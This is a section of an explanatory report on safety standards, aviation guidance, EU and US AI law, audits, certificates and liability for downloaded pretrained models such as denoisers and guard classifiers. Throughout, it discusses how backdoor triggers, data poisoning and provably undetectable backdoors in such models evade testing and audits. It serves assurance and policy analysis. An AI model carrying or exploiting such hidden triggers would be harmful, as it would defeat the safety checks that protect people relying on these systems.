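### Standards written for machine learning

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) extends this work to machine learning in cars. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. It covers AI systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds.

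ISO's final draft of the document lists a complete life cycle for datasets, from a safety analysis and written requirements through design, verification and validation to maintenance. A team that collects its own images can follow these steps, but a team that downloads a denoiser can usually follow them only for its test images, not for the images used to train the model.

The draft's clause headings on design, data and testing don't specifically mention third-party pretrained models. A developer using one would probably have to explain the missing data in the assurance argument, which has its own clause in ISO/PAS 8800. ISO says the document doesn't cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail, so it is unlikely to specify how much testing can compensate for unknown training data.

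For other industries, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024). It describes risk factors and methods for three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project to adopt it, describes the report's purpose as fostering awareness. A technical report sets no requirements, so this one does not determine whether a missing training record is acceptable.

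The report usefully sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Class II covers technology that doesn't fully fit those standards but for which additional methods can establish the necessary properties. Class III covers technology for which no such methods are known. A denoiser that only has to give good results on ordinary photographs could plausibly be in Class II, but Class III seems more accurate if it must also resist every hidden trigger.

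The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this into requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, formal work on the requirements began in May 2024. The part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, covers in general terms how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Developers can't yet rely on these drafts for an agreed answer about pretrained models.

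### What aviation allows for a bought-in model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written the most specific guidance on this question. EASA (2026) told a conference of civil aviation directors in September that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. Its learning assurance approach therefore covers how an applicant collects data, trains the model and tests the result. The applicant must also keep the training, validation and test data under version control.

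Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) covers trained models that an applicant buys or downloads. EASA expects the applicant to begin with an impact assessment, comparing the model's original purpose and operating conditions with the new ones and checking whether adequate technical documentation exists. The applicant then has to analyse whether the model's functions suit the new system.

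EASA applies most of its data requirements only to a new test dataset, so the applicant doesn't have to reconstruct the supplier's training data. For seven of the objectives on learning, the applicant can rely on the supplier's documentation. If that documentation is insufficient, the objectives apply in full, and an applicant without the training records may have no way to meet them. EASA's approach is stricter than the rules for SOUP because testing the component doesn't automatically make up for the missing records.

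The applicant must also identify functions of the model that the new system doesn't use and prepare to deactivate them. This could remove some opportunities for an attacker. For example, if a developer uses a text-to-image model only as a purifier, fixing the text prompt blocks any trigger an attacker would have typed there. But nobody can deactivate a function they don't know about, and a backdoor like DIFF2 uses the same weights as ordinary purification.

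EASA is similarly detailed about changes to an approved model. If the applicant moves to a newer version of the training software, all fifteen main learning objectives apply again. If the applicant moves the finished model to different hardware, the implementation objectives apply again instead. Those implementation checks would have to detect a backdoor that takes effect only when the weights change number format.

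Tests that thoroughly cover the operating conditions can still miss a trigger. EASA anticipates that applicants will measure performance for every pair of parameters that describe those conditions, such as rain with darkness. Ten parameters with five settings each give 45 pairs and 1,125 combinations to test. A trigger is a secret pattern, not one of the parameters, so the component could pass all 1,125 tests without the trigger ever appearing.

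*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that the limits of testing led researchers to formal verification, in which a program proves that a network has a stated property. Researchers used an early tool, Reluplex, to prove ten properties of experimental networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Those networks take five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft, and engineers can write down when the aircraft should turn. A purifier takes far more numbers, and engineers have no equally clear rule for its output.

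The aviation guidance is still changing. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which EASA presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation was to last three months. In June 2026, EASA proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds further techniques, including reinforcement learning, and systems with more autonomy. EASA (2026) accepted comments on Issue 03 until 12 August and still called it "proposed" in September. The UK regulator has also drafted a special condition for machine learning. CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* explains that this is because the existing certification rules for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover machine learning.

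### An assurance case for a downloaded denoiser

An assurance case is a written explanation of why a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, along with an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Safety engineers used assurance cases long before machine learning, partly because the format makes unsupported claims easy to find.

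The developer in the opening example wants to use a downloaded diffusion model as a purifier in front of a photograph classifier. The main claim is that the purifier protects the classifier well enough for this product. In this example, the product votes over noisy copies of each photograph, as in randomized smoothing. The developer has collected the following evidence, with test results invented for this example.

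| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The file is the model that OpenAI released | Files with the same hash are identical for all practical purposes | A matching hash obtained directly from OpenAI |
| The purifier turns a correct label into a wrong one for fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs | A random sample represents the photographs that the product receives | 150 such errors in 10,000 photographs |
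| For most photographs, no change shorter than 0.5 alters the label | The proof holds for any denoiser, including a backdoored one | Certificates for 700 of 1,000 sampled photographs |
| The strongest published attacks succeed less than 20% of the time | An ordinary attacker would use a known method | Results of attacks adapted to this purifier |
| No secret trigger with a larger change defeats the purifier | – | None |

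The result for ordinary photographs supports the corresponding claim with a small margin. The measured rate is 1.5%, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1.7%. The claim about published attacks could easily be false, since the TARO attack defeated two standard purifiers, but the developer can find out by testing.

Testing can't do the same for the claim about secret triggers. The matching hash rules out tampering by the person who uploaded the copy, but not poisoned training data. The developer could add the entropy test proposed by Li and colleagues, but a good result would show only that the model probably doesn't contain one kind of targeted backdoor. Listing that result beside the broader claim would hide the fact that the test doesn't establish it.

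The other rows can't compensate for this one, because the main claim needs all five claims to be true. If each of the first four has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one of them is false could be as high as 20%. The developer has no basis for estimating the chance that the fifth, the claim about triggers, is false.

The developer could restrict the main claim to attackers who don't know a secret trigger, and state that restriction openly. Alternatively, it could build the case around the consequences of failure, as IEC 62304 does when it assumes that software will fail. The main claim would then be that a wrong label does no serious harm, for example because a person reviews every label that leads to an important decision. To test this, the developer can temporarily replace the purifier with a program that returns images chosen to fool the classifier, and check whether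 the reviewers catch the wrong labels. This evidence comes from the developer's own system, whose design and records are available.

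## What do AI laws and outside audits oblige a supplier to show?

Safety standards put most of the work on the company that builds the finished product. AI laws could shift some of that work to the supplier, which has the training records, but few of these laws apply to suppliers of small or free models. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mainly according to how it is used, while the newest American state laws apply only to companies that train the largest models. None of these laws requires a supplier to prove that a model has no hidden trigger.

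### When is a purifier or filter a "safety component"?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the 2024 AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. The amended Act defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. A part fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. This definition is narrower than the engineering sense of the term. It excludes, for example, a filter that only blocks insults, because such a filter does not protect health or property.

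A safety component falls under the Act's strictest rules only if the Act also classes it as high-risk, which can happen in two ways. First, a component of a product with its own EU safety law, such as a medical device, toy or lift, is high-risk if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The rules apply to these components from 2 August 2028. Second, the Act lists sensitive uses, which include safety components in the operation of road traffic and of water, gas and electricity supplies. The rules apply to these uses from 2 December 2027.

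| Use of the model | Safety component under the Act? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser in a program that sorts photographs | No, a wrong label endangers nobody | No |
| Denoiser in a device that looks for skin cancer | Yes, a missed cancer endangers health | Yes, if the device needs third-party assessment |
| Denoiser in a camera that stops a factory robot when a person is near | Yes | Possibly, but mainly under machinery law |
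| Text filter for a general chatbot | Possibly, if its purpose includes preventing self-harm | No, unless the chatbot has a listed use |
| Text filter that blocks dangerous commands to a power grid | Yes | Probably |

The third row reflects the Omnibus, which moved most AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

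Under new provisions that Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates to August 2028, systems used solely for convenience or performance are not safety components, but a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. A purifier that meets this test is a safety component even if its developer describes it as a tool for improving image quality. Some borderline cases may change, because the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

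If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a device before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A skin-cancer device with a backdoored purifier could therefore stay on the market for years without an assessment under the Act.

### What the maker of a high-risk system must show

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against manipulated training data (data poisoning), manipulated pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning), and inputs designed to make the model err.

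A backdoor in a downloaded denoiser is clearly model poisoning if the developer fine-tunes the denoiser. The wording fits less well if the developer uses the denoiser unchanged, because the developer isn't using it to train anything. But a photograph with a trigger is still an input designed to cause an error, so the developer has to consider the attack either way.

The Act doesn't specify which evidence is enough. Detailed technical standards were supposed to do that, and their delay is one of the Omnibus's stated reasons for postponing the rules. Until the standards exist, nobody can say whether a clean scan, a certified radius or a human reviewer would satisfy Article 15.

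Some developers can use another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It covers products with digital elements, except medical devices, and requires manufacturers to take care when they integrate third-party components, including free software. The manufacturer's declaration must still demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so manufacturers that comply with general software security rules still have to consider whether a model has been poisoned.

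Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data. For systems that don't involve training a model, the criteria apply only to the testing data. The text seems to favour the stricter reading that a denoiser is a product of training whoever trained it, so its data must meet the criteria, which the developer usually has no way to show. A developer might argue instead that the exception covers a denoiser somebody else trained.

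In such a case, Annex VII of the Act entitles an outside assessor, called a notified body, to full access to the datasets where this is relevant and necessary. The notified body can demand further tests and, as a last resort, examine the trained model and its parameters. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again. These powers are the strongest in any of the regimes discussed here, but the notified body uses them on the developer, who can't hand over data that the supplier kept to itself.

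Some manufacturers can assess their own products without a notified body. The Omnibus preserves this option where the product's safety law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, provided that the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

### What a component supplier owes the developer

The manufacturer of the finished product carries these duties even if another company made the AI component. According to *Article 25*, the European Commission's official summary of that article, a manufacturer that sells an AI safety component under its own name counts as the component's "provider", the Act's term for the party responsible for a system on the market.

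Article 25(4) requires the manufacturer and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the manufacturer needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says the purpose is to let companies that rely on third-party inputs comply fully with the Act. For a paid purifier in a medical device, the agreement could give the manufacturer a list of datasets, intermediate versions of the weights for comparison, or a supervised visit to inspect the training data. Article 25(4) doesn't list these items, so the manufacturer has to negotiate for them.

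The duty doesn't apply to a supplier who publishes tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Omnibus made this exception slightly harder to read by adding "AI model" to the list of things that require an agreement but not to the list of free things that are exempt. A free denoiser is probably still exempt, because the exception treats general-purpose models as one kind of component, which implies that other models are components too. The European Commission's *Recital 89* supports this reading, since it exempts free "AI components" and only encourages their makers to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short descriptions of a model and its data.

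Another rule applies when somebody adapts a complete AI system for a high-risk use. If a hospital supplier adapts a company's text filter for online forums to screen messages in a medical product, the company must provide technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The company can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn the filter into a high-risk system. Even without such a statement, its list of known failure modes won't include a trigger that it doesn't know about or wants to conceal.

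### Documentation for general-purpose models

Article 53 places duties directly on suppliers of general-purpose AI models, whatever the model's eventual use. Suppliers must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, including the type and origin of the training data and how the supplier selected it. They must also publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy.

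A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a rough indicator: more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations in training, and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A common estimate of the operations is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the language model behind Qwen3Guard, had about 36 trillion tokens of training text, which gives $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Qwen3 therefore passes the threshold easily.

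Qwen3Guard itself is a harder case. It inherits that training but only classifies text, and under the guidelines a model limited to a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, isn't general-purpose even if its training exceeded the threshold. A guard model that applies any policy a developer writes, like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, is less obviously narrow. OpenAI's diffusion model for ImageNet takes no text prompt and does only one kind of task, so Article 53 almost certainly doesn't apply to it.

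Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model seldom becomes responsible under Article 53. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, the Commission's threshold is fine-tuning with more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million samples would take about $5.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, assuming 1,000 tokens per sample. That is about a ten-thousandth of the threshold, but more than enough training to plant a backdoor.

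Suppliers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for other companies, unless the Act classes the model as a systemic risk because of how powerful it is. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists this as one of the Act's four open-source exemptions. These suppliers must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary of training content. The summary names large datasets and prominent websites, which helps a developer see whether a model was trained on the public web. But it won't reveal 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to poison a model in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

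### State laws in the United States

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large AI companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls this a first for a US state AI law. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue.

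Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 took roughly one fifty-eighth of $10^{26}$ operations. Illinois's law applies to a company as large as OpenAI, but its main requirements concern the company's frontier models. Even if all 120 billion parameters of gpt-oss-safeguard were used for every token, the model would need about 139 trillion training tokens to reach $10^{26}$ operations, almost four times as many as Qwen3 received. An Illinois audit is therefore unlikely to examine any of the open-weight guard models that developers now download.

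The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's duties on safety planning and disclosure. The company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks that could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The plan must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, so an auditor might find that an employee could have tampered with a model unnoticed. If the company promises in its plan to scan for backdoors, the auditor can check whether it did so, but the law doesn't require the auditor to run a scan.

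The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the company may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The company publishes a redacted report. A company that fails to commission the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The law gives private parties no right to sue over violations, so a developer harmed by a defective model can't use it to claim damages.

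California and New York have laws for large AI companies that are similar to Illinois's. New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that neither the California law nor the New York law requires independent audits. The law firm expects the three states' laws to work as a national standard in practice, because the largest companies operate in all three.

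In September 2026, California also adopted two laws about auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI models (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It covers AI of any size, so the supplier of a denoiser could hire such an organisation, but the law doesn't require it. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025) describes an early version that would have protected the makers of certified models from lawsuits. The final version makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm, so a supplier with a clean audit could still lose if its model contained a backdoor.

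The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, and auditors must avoid financial ties that would compromise their independence. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Registration should make it harder for a supplier to hire a friendly auditor, but it doesn't determine which technical tests the auditor runs.

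### Federal promises

The relevant federal measures are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a review of models before release, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that companies can choose whether to take part and that the review applies only to "covered frontier models".

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories include Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, which all supply guard models. An external auditor could in principle examine those models as well as the companies' largest models. But the accord isn't legally enforceable, and it doesn't entitle a developer using these models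 to demand an audit or see the results.

### What private certificates cover

Suppliers can also buy certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard that sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. An auditor might check that the supplier has a procedure for recording where training data came from, that someone is responsible for it, and that staff followed it in a few sampled projects. This makes careless use of a contaminated dataset less likely. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its work, so it doesn't show that a particular model is safe, and it may not cover the department that trained the model.

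AIUC-1 comes closer to a product certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance, developed it for AI agents. It combines a review of safeguards with repeated adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the product leak data, follow malicious instructions or produce harmful answers. A developer's chatbot that contains a guard model could earn the certificate. The tests would cover the guard model as part of the product, but the testers would be unlikely to find the trigger, for the same reasons that the developer's own testers would be.

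Both certificates can become outdated. A supplier can replace a guard model the day after the tests, and regular retesting finds only changes that affect the tested behaviour. A developer who relies on a certificate should at least check that it names the product, the version and the date, and ask for the hash of the model file the testers used.

### How much access does an auditor need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model can't examine it thoroughly. They can see whether it fails on the inputs they try, but they can't study its parts separately, search efficiently for inputs that cause failures, or find out why a failure happened. Auditors who have the weights can use gradients to find inputs that make it fail, inspect its internal values, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. The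 paper also recommends access to the training data, code, documentation and the supplier's own test results.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used digital signatures to construct a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect through queries. An audit based only on queries therefore also can't support a claim that the model has no backdoor trigger.

The experimental evidence that deeper access helps auditors is weaker than one might expect, since tools that read a model's internal values helped little in *AuditBench*. Access to the weights lets auditors try more methods, but not all of these are reliable yet.

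Access to the training data has limits too. If 250 of Shieldstral's 54.1 million samples were poisoned and an auditor read 10,000 at random, the chance of seeing even one poisoned sample would be about 4.5%. Reading every sample, at five seconds each, would take one person more than 37 years of full-time work. The auditor therefore needs to run search programs over the data. Access that only allows reading documents in a supervised room can be nearly useless for finding poisoned samples.

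Suppliers have reasons to limit auditors' access. A leak of the weights could destroy most of a model's commercial value, and the training data may contain personal information or text that the supplier has no right to share. An auditor who learns how a filter makes its decisions could help people get around it. Audits also take staff time, and a damaging report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Capitol News Illinois reports that Illinois lawmakers amended the state's audit rules to include protocols for protecting proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

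Open-weight suppliers can't refuse access for fear of leaking the weights, since anyone can already download them. They withhold mostly the training data and intermediate versions of the model. A supplier could run an auditor's programs on its own machines and release only the results, which would protect the data while still allowing a search for suspicious samples. The auditor would have to check that the supplier had provided the same data it used for training, which is the problem proofs of training are meant to solve.

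*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a brief review from a deep investigation. The lowest involves an audit of limited duration, and the highest requires continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. The level matters for backdoors because an auditor who trusts the supplier's records can find mistakes but may miss sabotage. Even at the highest level, an auditor couldn't find a backdoor that is provably undetectable from the weights and data, but could check how the supplier chose its random numbers, which would rule out some known ways of building one.

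The proposal is for the largest AI companies. Applying the highest level to a free denoiser would probably cost far more than anyone earns from it, so developers who use the same model would have to share the cost.

### Warranties, liability and insurance

A developer who pays for a model can ask the supplier for promises that no law requires. The supplier could warrant that the file is the stated version, that its list of training datasets is complete, and that it hasn't knowingly added hidden behaviour. It could also agree to report any poisoning it discovers later. The supplier can't know that the model contains no backdoor, but a promise that it contains none could still be useful, because the supplier would have to pay if one turned up.

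The contract's liability limit matters as much as its wording. If the limit is a year's fees of $20,000 and a triggered filter causes a $2 million loss, the developer can recover only 1%. The developer must also prove the breach, which may be impossible from the weights alone. Saved inputs that caused the failure would be much better evidence, since anyone could run them through the model again.

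Free models usually come without any of these promises. OpenAI published its diffusion software under the MIT licence, and Qwen3Guard has the Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences exclude warranties and most liability.

A licence can't take away the rights of an injured person who never agreed to it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require the victim to prove negligence. If a defective purifier makes a medical device miss a cancer, the device manufacturer is liable even though another party trained the purifier. The purifier's maker may be liable too, but the directive excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity. An individual who uploads a denoiser as a hobby would probably be exempt, but it's less clear whether the exemption would cover a large company that gives away a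 model to attract customers.

The directive also exempts a manufacturer from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence seems to cover a provably undetectable backdoor. It covers a DIFF2 backdoor less clearly, because that attack was published in 2024 along with a test that detects some versions of it. Courts will have to decide how much scanning they expect, and manufacturers who did none will probably find the defence hard to use.

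Insurance can cover losses that the developer can't recover from anyone else. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there seem to be no documented losses from weight backdoors. They also have to consider that many customers may use the same model. Suppose 1,000 developers each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year, give or take $3 million. If all 1,000 use the same guard model and one trigger works against every copy, the average is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing.

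This may be partly why some insurers are cautious. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A developer who assumes an ordinary business policy covers a failed filter should check for such an exclusion.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it examines | Examiner's access | Is training examined? | Would it find a hidden trigger? | Who is liable |
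|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | The finished product or system | Documents, tests and datasets; weights as a last resort | Yes, if the developer has the records | Possibly, if the assessor searches for one | The product's manufacturer |
| EU documentation for general-purpose models | The supplier's documents | Regulators can demand more than developers see | The supplier describes it | No | The supplier, for breaking the documentation rules |
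| Illinois audit | A large company's compliance with its safety duties | "Reasonably necessary" materials, often on site | Only if needed to judge compliance | Unlikely | The company, through state penalties |
| California's approved verifiers | The risks of a model, if someone requests an assessment | Set by agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the tests | Ordinary liability law still applies |
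| White House accord | Internal controls | No enforceable right | Not guaranteed | Unlikely | Nobody, under the accord itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The supplier's management system | Procedures, records and staff | The procedures, seldom the data | No | Depends on contracts and general law |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | Evidence of safeguards, and tests of the product | Usually not | Only by chance | Depends on contracts, with insurance available |
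| Highest proposed assurance level | A company and its systems | Deep and continuous | Yes | More likely, but not guaranteed | Not settled |

The "possibly" in the first row depends on the notified body's skill as well as its powers. An assessor who orders Li and colleagues' entropy test for purifiers might detect a targeted DIFF2 backdoor, but one who only checks the manufacturer's accuracy tests would miss it.

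The developer of the photo-sorting program can't count on even that much. The program isn't high-risk, and the denoiser is free, far too small for the Illinois law and too specialised for Article 53. The developer could pay for a private assessment of the downloaded weights, but neither OpenAI nor whoever posted the copy would have to provide the training records.
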